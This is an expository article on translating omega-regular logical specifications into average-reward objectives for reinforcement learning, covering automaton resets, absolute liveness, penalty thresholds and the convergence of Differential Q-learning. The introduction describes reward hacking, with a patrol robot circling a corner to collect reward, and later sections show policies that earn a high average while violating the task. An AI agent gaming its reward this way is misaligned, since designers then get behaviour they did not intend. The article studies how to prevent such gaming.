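# Ashutosh Trivedi and co-authors on translating omega-regular specifications to average-reward objectives

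## Why turn a logical specification into an average reward?

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, a program that chooses actions, by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a numerical reward, and over time it learns to collect more. Somebody has to decide what earns those rewards. Ashutosh Trivedi, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Boulder, and five co-authors devised a method that derives them automatically from a task written in formal logic. The method suits agents that learn over one unbroken lifetime and maximise their average reward per step.

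Milad Kazemi, Mateo Perez, Fabio Somenzi, Sadegh Soudjani, Ashutosh Trivedi and Alvaro Velasquez developed the method together and list their names alphabetically. In 2022 they worked at the University of Colorado Boulder, Newcastle University and the US Air Force Research Laboratory. They presented the method that May at AAMAS, a conference on autonomous agents, as *Translating Omega-Regular Specifications to Average Objectives for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. An extended version, *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, appeared as a preprint in May 2025 and in the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research (JAIR) in March 2026. It adds complete proofs, covers a somewhat wider class of environments, and shows how an agent can pursue a second, ordinary reward once it satisfies the logical task.

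### The trouble with writing rewards by hand

A patrol robot that earns a point for every metre it drives may learn to circle in one corner of the building. Researchers call this reward hacking, where an agent collects the reward without doing what its designer intended. In the University of Colorado Boulder's *Trivedi seeks to democratize artificial intelligence through CAREER award* (2022), Trivedi compares reinforcement learning to training a dog, which learns to bark at food if it is rewarded at the wrong moment. The US National Science Foundation award provides $600,000 over five years to support tools that would free programmers from translating the outcomes they want into rewards. In the abstract of a talk, *Theoretical Foundations of Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, Trivedi says that the people who do this translation are often not experts and work under heavy time pressure.

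The remedy Trivedi proposes comes from formal methods, the branch of computer science that states and checks requirements mathematically. On his web page, he contrasts his work with industry's pursuit of artificial general intelligence. He wants people to be able to give AI systems goals and constraints in ways that are "precise, transparent, and verifiable", and cites pacemaker controllers that learn from formal safety requirements as an example. The University of Colorado Boulder's profile of him describes the goal as systems whose behaviour people can specify, verify and explain. Automatic translation removes the risk that someone will turn a correct requirement into a reward for different behaviour, though the formula itself can still be wrong.

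### Tasks, automata and memory

The environment in this line of work is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, and a probability for each next state given the current state and action. Each state is labeled with simple facts that hold there, such as "charger". A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and a positional policy depends only on the current state. The agent does not know the probabilities. In model-free learning, it learns from experience which actions lead to more reward, without ever estimating the probabilities.

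Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes tasks over infinite sequences of labels. Two of its operators are F, "eventually", and G, "always". A patrol robot that must keep returning to its charger has the task GF charger, which means that at every moment another visit to the charger lies ahead. A heating controller that may overshoot at first but must settle has the task FG in-range, which means that from some point on the temperature stays in range. Neither formula sets a deadline, so the robot may stay away for a million steps, and the controller may stay out of range for any finite time.

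Positional policies in the MDP are often too weak for such tasks. In *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues (2019) gave a simulated nursery robot the job of alternating forever between checking on a baby and returning to its charger. On a square between the two places, the right direction depends on which one the robot visited last, which can't be determined from the square alone.

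A Büchi automaton provides the missing memory. It has finitely many states and moves between them as it reads labels, and some of its transitions are marked as accepting. It accepts an infinite sequence if some run on that sequence takes accepting transitions infinitely often. A simplified nursery task needs only two states, "charger next" and "baby next". Reading "charger" in the state "charger next" moves the automaton to "baby next", and reading "baby" there moves it back along an accepting transition, so each accepting transition marks one finished round. The omega-regular specifications are the sets of sequences that Büchi automata can recognise, and LTL can express many but not all of them.

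The product runs the MDP and the automaton side by side, so each of its states pairs a square on the floor with a state of the automaton. A positional policy is enough for an optimal result in the product, and on the floor that same policy uses finite memory. The full nursery task also forbids a danger zone and requires the robot to notify an adult if the baby wakes. Its automaton has 47 states and the product has 940. The agent can track its state in the product without a map of the environment, because it has the automaton and can advance it after each observation. An automaton that also outputs a numerical reward on each transition is called a reward machine, and it lets an ordinary learning algorithm handle a task that depends on history.

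Some automata are nondeterministic, which means that the same input can allow a choice of next states. For FG in-range, the choice is when to start requiring the temperature to stay in range forever. A Büchi automaton is good-for-MDPs if, in every MDP, an agent can make these choices without seeing the future and still reach the highest satisfaction probability that any policy could achieve. Every omega-regular specification has such an automaton.

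### Two ways to score an endless run

An agent that never stops collects infinitely many rewards, and their plain sum usually diverges. Discounting is the common way out. It multiplies each reward by a power of a discount factor λ between 0 and 1, so that later rewards count for less. The average-reward criterion instead divides the total by the number of steps. Writing rᵢ for the reward at step i, Kazemi and colleagues define the two scores of a policy as

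$$\mathrm{Disc}_\lambda=\lim_{N\to\infty}\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lambda^{i-1}r_i\Big],\qquad \mathrm{Avg}=\liminf_{N\to\infty}\frac{1}{N}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{N}r_i\Big].$$

The lim inf defines the average reward even for policies whose running average never converges. Every finite MDP has an optimal policy whose running average converges, and for that policy the lim inf is an ordinary limit.

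Suppose one policy earns a reward of 1 now and nothing afterwards, while another earns 1 at step 100, again at step 200, and so on forever. With a discount factor of λ = 0.9, the first policy is worth 1 and the second is worth 0.9⁹⁹ + 0.9¹⁹⁹ + …, or about 0.00003, so a discounting agent prefers the first. Their average rewards are 0 and 0.01, so an agent maximizing average reward prefers the second. If the reward stands for a visit to the charger, only the second policy satisfies GF charger.

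A larger discount factor also corrects the order, since the stream is worth more than the single reward once λ exceeds about 0.993. But if the visits came every 1,000 steps, λ would have to exceed about 0.9993, and in an unknown environment the spacing between visits is not known in advance.

### How strong is the case against discounting?

This dependence on the unknown environment is one of Kazemi and colleagues' main objections to discounting in continuing tasks, where the environment is never reset. They take much of their case from *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (Naik, Shariff and colleagues, 2019). In a small example from that paper, one action gives a reward of 1 immediately and another gives a reward of 2 after five steps. Changing the discount factor changes which action is best, so the factor is part of the problem statement rather than just a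 setting of the algorithm.

The other practical objection is that discount factors near 1 make learning slow and unstable. Discounted methods converge because each round of exact updates multiplies the error in the value estimates by at most the discount factor λ. Guaranteeing a tenfold reduction in error takes 22 rounds when λ is 0.9 and about 2,300 when λ is 0.999.

Naik and colleagues also argue, more radically, that discounting may not define an optimal policy when the agent uses a neural network. Under discounting, a policy is optimal if it is best from every state. Such a policy exists when the agent can represent every possible policy in a table. A neural network cannot represent them all, and among those it can, one may do better from some states and worse from others, with no single score to rank them. The average reward provides that score. This is a serious point about large-scale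 learning, but it matters less here because Kazemi and colleagues use Differential Q-learning with a table.

There are some good defenses of discounting. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023) proves that every finite MDP has a discount factor below 1 above which discounted-optimal policies are also optimal on average. *A Computationally Efficient Algorithm for Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward Linear MDPs* (2025) solves an average-reward problem by way of a discounted one with a carefully chosen factor. Naik's 2019 paper had already granted that a critical factor exists, but disputed that a learner could find it.

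The reply on instability is more practical. Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Centering*, observed that a discounted value contains a constant equal to the average reward divided by 1 − λ, which becomes much larger than the differences between states as λ approaches 1. In their three-state example, the value of one state grows from 6.15 at λ = 0.8 to 101.01 at λ = 0.99. Subtracting the average reward from every reward changes these values to 1.15 and 1.01. On small problems, this centering allowed discount factors very close to 1 without loss of performance. Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, tested the idea on larger problems involving simulated robots and Atari games. It helped widely, but long-run performance still fell as the discount factor approached 1, though much less sharply than without centering.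 Centering therefore weakens the objection but does not remove it, and it works by estimating the average reward, which is what the rival criterion maximises.

Three of the six authors, Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, defend discounting differently in *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (2023), written with Alur and others, which builds discounting into the logic. Their example is a safe state with two actions. One keeps the agent safe forever, the other leads out with a tiny probability δ, and the agent does not know which is which. If δ may be arbitrarily small, no fixed number of trials is enough to tell the actions apart, so no algorithm can guarantee a near-optimal policy after a known amount of experience. Discounting makes this guarantee possible because a failure in the distant future hardly affects the score, so both actions score well. Alur and colleagues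 note that average reward is as sensitive to small probabilities as ordinary LTL is. However, discounting changes the task from "always safe" to "safe for as long as possible", with a score for how long.

Average reward has drawbacks too. *Bridging the Gap Between Average and Discounted TD Learning* (2026) points out that the basic update for evaluating a policy is no longer guaranteed to shrink errors under any measure of error, and that the convergence theory is less developed. Differential Q-learning has a convergence guarantee only under certain conditions on the environment, chiefly that the MDP is communicating, meaning that the agent can get from every state to every other under some policy. The method of Kazemi and colleagues also still depends on an unknown threshold, since it includes a penalty that must be large enough for the environment at hand. On my reading of the dispute among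 these papers, their better argument would be that average reward fits the meaning of a task such as GF charger, because both concern the endless run.

### Earlier translations, and why they needed resets

Two groups had already turned omega-regular tasks into rewards for model-free learning, both with discounting. In *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Hahn, Perez, Somenzi, Trivedi and colleagues turned the endless task into one of reaching an artificial target state, which they added to the product. Whenever the agent takes an accepting transition, it jumps to the target with a small probability 1 − ζ and otherwise carries on. A run with infinitely many accepting transitions reaches the target with probability 1, while a run with only three reaches it with probability of about 3 percent at ζ = 0.99, an error that vanishes as ζ approaches 1. Hahn and colleagues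 proved that above some threshold for ζ, every policy that maximises the chance of reaching the target also maximises the chance of satisfying the task. An ordinary discounted algorithm can then learn to reach the target.

The drawback is that when ζ is near 1, the agent may take hundreds of accepting transitions before it earns any reward, as the same group acknowledged in *Faithful and Effective Reward Schemes for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning of Omega-Regular Objectives*.

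Bozkurt and colleagues reward the agent along the way. At each accepting state, the agent receives a reward of 1 − γ_B, and later rewards are discounted by γ_B. All other states give no reward and use a discount factor γ that is much closer to 1. If both factors approach 1, and γ does so faster, the value of a policy approaches its probability of satisfying the task. They used γ_B = 0.99 and γ = 0.99999. With these settings, a policy that always reaches an accepting state every 100 steps has a value of about 0.91, close to the correct value of 1. If it reaches one only every 10,000 steps, the value drops to about 0.10, although the policy is still certain to satisfy the task. Here too, the right factors depend on the environment.

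Both groups trained in episodes and reset the environment after each one. In Hahn's construction, reaching the target ends the run, and learning resumes from the start. The automaton's guesses create a further need for resets. For the task "eventually always a, or eventually always b", the automaton guesses which half will come true and cannot go back after a wrong guess. Bozkurt and colleagues say that the agent can correct such a guess in the next episode. An agent with a single lifetime has no next episode, so an early mistake can permanently cut it off from every reward. In that case the product of the environment and the automaton is not communicating, even if the environment is.

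Resets also help learning in ordinary tasks. When Wan and colleagues added rare random resets to a simulated swimming robot's environment, the final reward rate of SAC, a standard algorithm, rose by 1,384 percent. Much of the benefit came from keeping the robot near familiar states. But a warehouse or a power plant can't be reset this way.

Hahn and colleagues showed in 2018 why simply replacing the discounted sum with an average would not solve the problem. Suppose each accepting transition earns a reward of 1. One policy always takes an accepting transition every ten steps. A second policy takes one at every step in half of its runs and never takes one in the other half. The expected averages are 0.1 and 0.5, so the agent picks the second policy, even though it fails half the time. Kazemi and colleagues therefore restrict the tasks to those that no finite history can cause to fail, and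 let the agent return the automaton, but not the environment, to its initial state.

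## How does the translation work, and which tasks does it cover?

### Paying for accepting transitions is not enough

The obvious translation turns the Büchi automaton for the task into a reward machine that gives a reward of 1 for each accepting transition and 0 otherwise. In the counterexample by Hahn and colleagues, this reward favoured a policy that fails in half of its runs. That can only happen if the agent cannot reach the accepting transitions after failing, because otherwise a policy that did so would earn a higher average and satisfy the task in every run. A communicating product would therefore remove the problem and also meet the main condition for Differential Q-learning to converge.

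This may be impossible, even in a communicating environment, if the automaton cannot undo its guesses. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* gives the example (FG a) ∨ (FG ¬a), which means that from some point on, a either always holds or never holds. The automaton starts in a waiting state and can stay there as long as the agent likes. When a holds, the agent can commit the automaton to "a from now on", and when a fails, to "not-a from now on". Each committed state has an accepting loop, but no path leads from one to the other or back to waiting.

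Suppose a holds at place A but not at place B, and the agent can walk between them. At A, a gust blows the agent to B in one step out of a hundred, while B is sheltered. An agent that commits to "a from now on" at A earns 1 per step for about a hundred steps, until the wind carries it to B. The automaton can then no longer accept, and the reward is 0 forever. Committing at B would have earned 1 per step forever, but the agent can no longer switch to that choice. Kazemi and colleagues made the same point in 2022 with the task F(G a ∨ GF b), whose automaton also forces an irrevocable choice.

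### Resetting the automaton, and only the automaton

The remedy keeps the automaton and adds one action, written ε, which is the automaton reset. The agent can take it in any state. It returns the automaton to its initial state q₀ and leaves the environment exactly as it is. The reward for moving from automaton state q to q′ on input x is

$$\rho(q,x,q')=\begin{cases}c & \text{if } x=\varepsilon,\\ 1 & \text{if } (q,x,q') \text{ is an accepting transition},\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

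where the penalty c is a negative number, large enough in size to make endless resetting a losing policy.

Both versions of the paper illustrate the construction with the task FG a in a world of two states, A, where a holds, and B, where it does not. From either state, the agent can stay or move to the other, and its moves always succeed. The automaton has three states, "waiting", "committed" and "failed". It can stay in "waiting" whatever label it reads. When it reads a there, the agent can also commit, guessing that a will hold from now on. In "committed", each further a takes an accepting loop, while a single not-a leads to "failed", which has no exit except the reset. The product always reads the label of the world state the agent is leaving.

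The agent's run could start as follows, with c = −10. At step 3 it tries the move to B, because a learning agent has to try actions to find out how good they are.

| Step | Place | Automaton | What the agent does | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | waiting | commits and stays at A | 0 |
| 2 | A | committed | stays at A | 1 |
| 3 | A | committed | moves to B | 1 |
| 4 | B | committed | moves back to A, too late | 0 |
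| 5 | A | failed | stays at A | 0 |
| 6 | A | failed | resets the automaton | −10 |
| 7 | A | waiting | commits and stays at A | 0 |
| 8 onward | A | committed | stays at A | 1 per step |

Without the reset, every reward from step 4 onward would be 0, although the agent is in the right place. With it, the first seven rewards add up to −8 and every later reward is 1, so the average after N steps is 1 − 15/N. That is 0.85 after 100 steps and 0.999985 after a million. A hundred such detours in a row would still leave the average at 0.9985 after a million steps. Any finite number of resets leaves the limit of the average unchanged.

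Resetting at a steady rate lowers the average reward. A policy that resets once every 20 steps earns at most (19 − 10)/20 = 0.45 per step, however long it runs, and a large enough penalty would make this negative.

Between these cases lies a loophole. Imagine a policy that holds a for one step, visits B, resets, holds a for two steps, visits B, resets, then holds it for three, and so on. It visits B infinitely often and so fails FG a. But its resets become rarer and rarer. If each visit to B adds one reset and two unrewarded steps, the average is 0.76 after 100 rounds, 0.97 after 1,000 and 0.997 after 10,000, and it approaches the same value of 1 that staying at A achieves. Such a policy has to remember an ever-growing count, which no positional policy in the product can do. The guarantee for the translation therefore covers only positional policies, which are the kind that Differential Q-learning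 produces. (The published example leaves out the visits to B. Without them, a would hold at every moment and the policy would satisfy the task, since automaton resets do not change what happens in the environment.)

### Hard resets

In the table, the agent chooses to reset at step 6. It can take a while to learn this choice because, in the failed state, every ordinary action gives 0 and the reset gives −10. The reset looks like the worst option until the agent has learned what rewards can follow it.

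Hard resets shorten this phase. An automaton state is coaccessible if some path leads from it to an accepting transition. If a state has no such path, like "failed", the designer can redirect all its outgoing transitions to the initial state, with reward c. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* recommends redirecting the incoming transitions instead, so that the agent never enters the state. In the example, the automaton would then go straight from "committed" to "waiting" at step 4, and the agent would skip the two steps it spent in "failed". The redirection doesn't change which runs are accepted, and the formal results still hold.

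The designer can identify some hopeless states from the automaton alone, but others are hopeless only because of the environment. Suppose an automaton for "a again and again, or b again and again" lets the agent pick one of the two in advance, and b never occurs in the environment. The state for b still has a path to an accepting transition in the automaton, so no hard reset applies. The agent has to learn that this branch earns no reward and then choose to reset.

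### The product during learning

The agent can track its product state as it goes, so nobody has to construct the product in advance. An ordinary action in the product pairs an environment action with one of the next automaton states that the current label allows. At A with the automaton waiting, two moves and two choices (wait or commit) make four pairs, and the reset is a fifth action. At B the agent cannot commit, so it has only three actions. The two-state example has six product states and 20 state-action pairs, and Differential Q-learning stores one number for each pair.

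With the resets added, the product is communicating whenever the environment is. The proof begins with any two product states that the agent can reach from the start, (s, q), where it is now, and (s′, q′), where it needs to go.

1. Because the environment is communicating, some policy leads from s to the environment's initial state s₀ with positive probability. The automaton moves along in the meantime and ends up in some state or other.
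2. An automaton reset now puts the product in (s₀, q₀), its initial state.
3. From the initial state, (s′, q′) is reachable, because the proof considers only reachable states.

Joining these steps gives a route from (s, q) to (s′, q′) with positive probability. The first step assumes that the automaton has a move for every label. Where a move is missing, a "failed" state can supply it. The agent gets back to s₀ by its own actions, whereas in an environment reset somebody has to put it there.

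This argument doesn't depend on the task, so automaton resets would make the product communicating for G a ("always a") just as they do for FG a. The method still excludes G a because resets would change what the agent is learning to do.

### Absolute liveness

The tasks that survive automaton resets are the absolute liveness specifications, a class that comes from Sistla (1994), in *Safety, Liveness and Fairness in Temporal Logic*, a paper on verifying concurrent programs. A set L of infinite sequences is an absolute liveness specification if

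$$L\neq\emptyset\quad\text{and}\quad uw\in L\ \text{ for every finite sequence } u \text{ and every } w\in L.$$

This means that some sequence satisfies the task, and that adding any finite history before a satisfying sequence gives another satisfying sequence. Sistla proved that a linear temporal logic formula φ has this property exactly when it is satisfiable and equivalent to Fφ, "eventually φ". If the run from some later moment onward satisfies φ, everything before that moment is a finite history, so the whole run satisfies φ too.

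| Task | Qualifies? | Effect of a finite history in front |
|---|---|---|
| F a (eventually a) | yes | a still occurs, only later |
| GF a (a again and again) | yes | infinitely many occurrences remain |
| FG a (from some point on, always a) | yes | the settling point moves back |
| G a (always a) | no | a single not-a breaks the task |
| a ∨ F b (a now, or eventually b) | no | "now" refers to a different moment |
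| G(request → F grant) (every request is eventually granted) | no | a request in front may never get its grant |

The last two are liveness specifications in the usual, weaker sense that every finite history has some continuation that satisfies them. Absolute liveness demands more, since every satisfying sequence has to work as the continuation. For the last task, Sistla gives the counterexample of a run with no requests and no grants, which satisfies the task until someone puts a single request in front. (A later remark in the same paper counts this task as absolutely live, but the counterexample is correct.)

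Designers can combine tasks and stay within the class. The union of two absolute liveness specifications is also an absolute liveness specification, and so is their intersection if some sequence satisfies both. The simplified nursery job, visiting the baby and the charger infinitely often, is in the class because it can be written as GF baby ∧ GF charger. The full job is outside the class because it also forbids entering a danger zone.

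*Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* proves that a deterministic automaton describes an absolute liveness specification exactly when every reachable state accepts at least the sequences that the initial state accepts, which gives a mechanical test for membership. The "only if" half fails for nondeterministic automata, as FG a shows. From "committed", the automaton accepts only the sequences in which a holds from now on, far fewer than it accepts from "waiting". The other sequences still satisfy the task after the agent commits, and a reset lets the automaton accept them again.

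### Why resets are harmless only for these tasks

Suppose the automaton resets only finitely many times during a run and takes accepting transitions forever after the last reset. Since each reset returns it to its initial state, it accepts the part of the run after the last one. The reward machine keeps no record of the agent's history before that reset, but this history is finite. If an absolute liveness specification holds for a run, it still holds when any finite history is added in front, so the complete run satisfies the task.

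The 2026 article also expresses this with ranks. Ordinary transitions get rank 1, accepting transitions rank 2 and resets rank 3. A run is accepted if the highest rank that recurs forever is 2, and rejected otherwise. A run with endless resets is therefore rejected, however many accepting transitions it contains, and the automaton still recognises exactly the original task. The penalty c is an imperfect numerical substitute for rank 3, because resets that become ever rarer still recur forever, but their average penalty is zero.

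Suppose a robot must never enter the storeroom. It starts in the hall and can reach the office either along a corridor or through the storeroom. Its automaton gives a reward of 1 for each step outside the storeroom and moves to a failed state if the robot enters. A robot that takes the corridor and stays in the office averages 1. A robot that goes through the storeroom, receives the reset penalty c once and then stays in the office also averages 1. The averages are equal for every choice of c, even though the first robot is certain to satisfy the task and the second is certain to violate it. Without resets, the automaton would have stayed in its failed state and the second robot would have averaged 0, correctly reflecting the violation.

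The limitation therefore comes from combining average reward with a memory that the agent can erase. In *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives*, Le, Wagner and colleagues (2024) show why memory matters with the example of a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once. If the reward depends only on the current move, every correct policy earns the same average reward as a policy that never visits the station, because they all end up driving the same loop forever. A reward machine that counts the visits can reward them differently. With permanent records of this kind, Le and colleagues translate every omega-regular task into average reward, but the resulting product generally has parts that the agent cannot move between, so the guarantee for Differential Q-learning no longer applies.

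### What the restriction costs

The main tasks excluded are safety specifications, which require that something bad never happens. Any violation shows up after finitely many steps, and absolute liveness has to allow such a history, so the only safety specification in the class is the trivial one that every sequence satisfies. Alpern and Schneider (1985) proved in *Defining Liveness* that every specification is the intersection of a safety part and a liveness part. Many real requirements have a substantial safety part and are therefore excluded, such as a rule that a pacemaker must never leave more than a set time between beats.

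Someone who wants to use the method anyway can put F in front of the specification. "Never enter the storeroom" then becomes FG ¬storeroom, "from some point on, never enter the storeroom". This is a much weaker requirement, since a robot that enters every day for ten years and then stops still satisfies it. Stopping sooner would not increase the average reward either, because no finite number of entries affects it. Similarly, "every request is eventually granted" becomes a task that permits any finite number of ignored requests.

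Kazemi and colleagues also assume that the environment is communicating. They justify this by saying that it allows the agent "to correct early mistakes". If a robot can fall down a stairwell and not get up, its environment is not communicating. The communicating assumption rules out physically permanent mistakes, and the restriction on tasks rules out mistakes that are permanent according to the specification. Many of the mistakes people most want a controller to avoid are permanent in one of these senses.

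Trivedi and his co-authors reply that absolute liveness covers a broad range of practically relevant tasks, and that Fφ captures the eventual satisfaction of any specification φ. They do not survey the specifications engineers write, but their claim of breadth has formal support. The class contains tasks of the form "for some k, aₖ always holds from some point on, and bₖ holds infinitely often". As the number of alternatives grows, an automaton that accepts by ranks needs more ranks, so the restriction to absolute liveness does not limit how many ranks a task can require.

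For patrolling, recharging or settling into a temperature range, replacing φ with Fφ ("eventually φ") doesn't change the task. If φ is a prohibition, however, the agent may break it any finite number of times and still earn the best possible average reward. A designer who needs the prohibition itself would have to enforce it another way, such as by removing the forbidden actions before learning starts.

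## What is proved, and what must be assumed?

### The main lemma

For absolute liveness tasks in a communicating environment, Kazemi and colleagues prove that there is a threshold c\* < 0 such that, for every reset penalty c below c\*, any positional policy that maximizes average reward in the product also maximizes the probability of satisfying the task. The proof sorts the positional policies by how often they reset.

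A policy that never resets receives only rewards of 0 and 1, so its average reward is at least 0. A policy with a negative average reward therefore cannot be optimal.

Now take a policy that keeps resetting forever, and let p be the long-run fraction of its steps that are resets. Every other step earns at most 1. A finite product has only finitely many positional policies, so this fraction has a smallest value among those that reset forever, p_min, which is greater than 0. Kazemi and colleagues set c\* = −1/p_min. For any c below that,

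$$\mathrm{Avg}\;\le\; p\,c+(1-p)\;<\;-\frac{p}{p_{\min}}+(1-p)\;\le\;-1+(1-p)\;=\;-p\;<\;0,$$

so such a policy cannot be optimal.

An optimal policy therefore stops resetting at some point. It may end up circulating in one of several parts of the product, but all of them must have the same average reward, because otherwise the agent could do better by travelling to the best one. If that average is positive, each part contains an accepting transition, which the agent takes infinitely often. The automaton then accepts the run from the last reset onward, and absolute liveness extends this to the whole run, so the policy satisfies the task with probability 1.

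If the best average is 0, no policy can satisfy the task, and all policies are equally good. At this point the published proof includes the claim that no policy can even reach an accepting transition, which is too strong. Suppose the task is FG a, and a holds in only one place, where a gust blows the agent away in one step out of a hundred. The agent can commit there and take about 99 accepting transitions before the gust comes, but it can't make a hold forever. The conclusion still holds, because if some policy could satisfy the task, the product would contain a region where the agent could take accepting transitions forever without resetting. The agent could travel there and earn a positive average.

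### Why the probability is always 0 or 1

*Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* adds that the best satisfaction probability in this setting is always 0 or 1. If it is above 0, the product contains a region of the kind just described, and the agent can reach it from anywhere else with positive probability. The agent can try again after each failure. If each attempt has a one in ten chance of success, the chance of failing 100 times in a row is about 0.00003. Earlier failures don't matter, because no finite history can prevent the agent from satisfying an absolute liveness task later.

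In a safety task, by contrast, the agent may be unable to succeed with certainty. A robot that must cross an icy patch once without slipping, and slips in one crossing out of ten, succeeds with probability at most 0.9. The lemma's assumptions exclude such cases, so the method only has to determine whether the agent can satisfy the task with certainty, and how. The size of the average reward gives no further information about the probability. A policy that earns 0.05 per step without endless resets can satisfy its task just as surely as one that earns 1.

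### How large the penalty has to be

An invented example shows what happens when the penalty is too small. The task is (FG a) ∨ (GF b), so either a must eventually hold forever or b must occur infinitely often. The environment has two loops, and the agent can move between them.

The first loop has ten states, nine of them labeled a, and b never occurs there. The agent can commit at the first a for no reward, earn 1 at each of the next eight, and reset before the tenth state breaks the commitment. Including the reset, a lap takes eleven steps, so the agent earns an average of (8 + c)/11 per step, but this policy never satisfies the task. On the second loop, b occurs once every 20 steps, so the agent earns an average of 0.05 per step and satisfies the task with certainty.

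At c = −1 the first loop has an average reward of 0.64, and an agent that maximises its average reward learns the failing policy. The second loop has the higher average only if 8 + c is less than 0.55, so c must be below −7.45. The lemma's threshold, c\*, is stricter. The failing policy resets once every eleven steps, so p_min is at most 1/11 and c\* is −11 or lower.

Knowing the map of the environment is not enough to choose c. In a variant of the example, the first loop is replaced with a place where a holds until a gust blows the agent out, on average once in a million steps. With c = −1,000, an agent that goes back, resets and commits again after each gust earns an average reward of about 0.999 but is certain to violate the task. The second loop earns a higher average only when c is below about −950,000. Because gusts can be arbitrarily rare, no fixed penalty is safe in every environment.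 The convergence theorem guarantees success "for a suitable value of c" but gives no procedure for finding one.

The restriction to positional policies matters for the same reason. A policy that resets forever but ever more rarely has a long-run reset rate of zero, so no penalty can rule it out. A finite-memory policy that resets forever has a positive reset rate, but that rate can be lower the more memory the policy has, so no single p_min works for all such policies.

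### Finding the optimal policy

Differential Q-learning keeps a value Q(s, a) for each state s and action a of the product, and one estimate r̄ of the best average reward. After the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in s′, the algorithm computes an error and corrects both estimates:

$$\delta=r-\bar r+\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a),\qquad Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\,\delta,\qquad \bar r\leftarrow\bar r+\eta\,\alpha\,\delta.$$

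The step size α controls how fast the values change, and η scales the change in r̄. Suppose Q(s, a) is 2, r̄ is 0.5, the reward is 1 and the best value in the next state is 3. The error is 1 − 0.5 + 3 − 2 = 1.5. With α and η both at 0.1, Q(s, a) rises to 2.15 and r̄ to 0.515.

These formulas also show why a designer can't just choose an enormous penalty. With c = −950,000 and the same settings, the agent's first reset lowers r̄ by about 9,500, although the true best average lies between 0 and 1. The algorithm then has to correct that error over later updates.

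The 2026 article lists five conditions under which r̄ converges to the best average:

- (a) the MDP is communicating;
- (b) the Bellman equation, which the correct values satisfy, has only one solution up to an added constant;
- (c) the step sizes shrink appropriately;
- (d) the agent updates every state-action pair infinitely often;
- (e) the most-updated pair receives at most a bounded multiple of the updates of the least-updated pair.

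The automaton resets satisfy (a). Conditions (c) to (e) concern how the designer runs the algorithm. They are stricter than for discounted Q-learning, which converges if every state-action pair keeps receiving updates and its step sizes shrink suitably. Wan, Yu and Sutton (2024), in *On Convergence of Average-Reward Q-Learning in Weakly Communicating Markov Decision Processes*, attribute the difference to the average-reward update, which does not in general shrink errors. They also require the updates to be spread evenly over time. With step sizes proportional to 1/n, where n counts the pair's updates, it is enough that the agent's exploration policy eventually stops changing and still tries everything.

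Condition (d) creates a problem for an agent with a single lifetime. If it explores forever, it will keep leaving the places where a holds, so its run violates FG a even when the policy in its table is correct. To satisfy the task, the agent has to stop exploring at some point and follow the table. Absolute liveness means that its earlier behavior can't then make the run fail, but the theorem doesn't establish when it is safe to stop.

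### Two equally good places to settle

Condition (b) is the doubtful one. The Bellman equation for average reward is

$$q(s,a)=r(s,a)-\bar r+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\max_{a'}q(s',a').$$

Adding the same number to every q gives another solution, since both sides of the equation change by the same amount. According to Wan, Yu and Sutton, a communicating MDP has further solutions exactly when an optimal policy can settle in either of two separate sets of states and travelling between them forever would lower the average reward.

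This situation can arise with (FG a) ∨ (FG ¬a), the task that the 2026 article uses to motivate automaton resets. An example is a world with two places, A where a holds and B where it does not, in which every move succeeds and c is −10. The agent can settle at A, committed to "a from now on", or at B, committed to "not-a from now on", and receives a reward of 1 per step either way. To switch from A to B, it moves (reward 1), resets (−10) and commits again (0). Its total over these three steps is −9, which is 12 less than the 3 it would have received by staying. The Bellman equation then allows the values of the two settled states to differ by any amount up to 12 in either direction, and condition (b) fails. The condition also fails for plain FG a if a place where a does not hold lies between two places where it does.

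The article lists (b) but neither assumes it for the product nor proves it, so the convergence theorem doesn't follow from the five conditions as stated. Wan and Sutton (2022) later closed this gap in *On Convergence of Average-Reward Off-Policy Control Algorithms in Weakly Communicating MDPs*. They showed, without assuming (b), that in a communicating MDP the algorithm's table approaches the set of solutions, and the average reward of the policy read from the table approaches the best possible. There are only finitely many such policies, so the policy is exactly optimal from some point on.

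Yu, Wan and Sutton (2025), in *Average-reward reinforcement learning in semi-Markov decision processes via relative value iteration*, report that earlier convergence proofs for this family of algorithms also had gaps in the step showing that the estimates stay bounded. *Asynchronous Stochastic Approximation with Applications to Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2024) supplied the missing argument. Wan, Yu and Sutton's 2024 convergence proof uses that argument, covers Differential Q-learning, and does not need (b).

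The values may still drift among the solutions instead of converging to one. Yu and colleagues give extra conditions on step sizes and update frequencies under which the values converge to a single solution, though chance determines which one. The drift is harmless for the logical task because every solution yields an optimal policy.

### Environments with a one-way start

The 2026 article also relaxes the assumption that the environment is communicating. In a weakly communicating MDP, the agent may start in states that it will eventually leave for good whatever it does, as long as it can move freely among the remaining states. An example is a robot that starts on a ramp, eventually rolls down into a hall, and can't climb back.

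In return, the class of tasks must be smaller. Suppose the task is F a, and a holds only on the ramp. A robot that passes a on its way down has satisfied the task, and its automaton records this and gives a reward of 1 per step from then on. A single exploratory reset in the hall erases the record, and the robot can never restore it, so the product is not weakly communicating.

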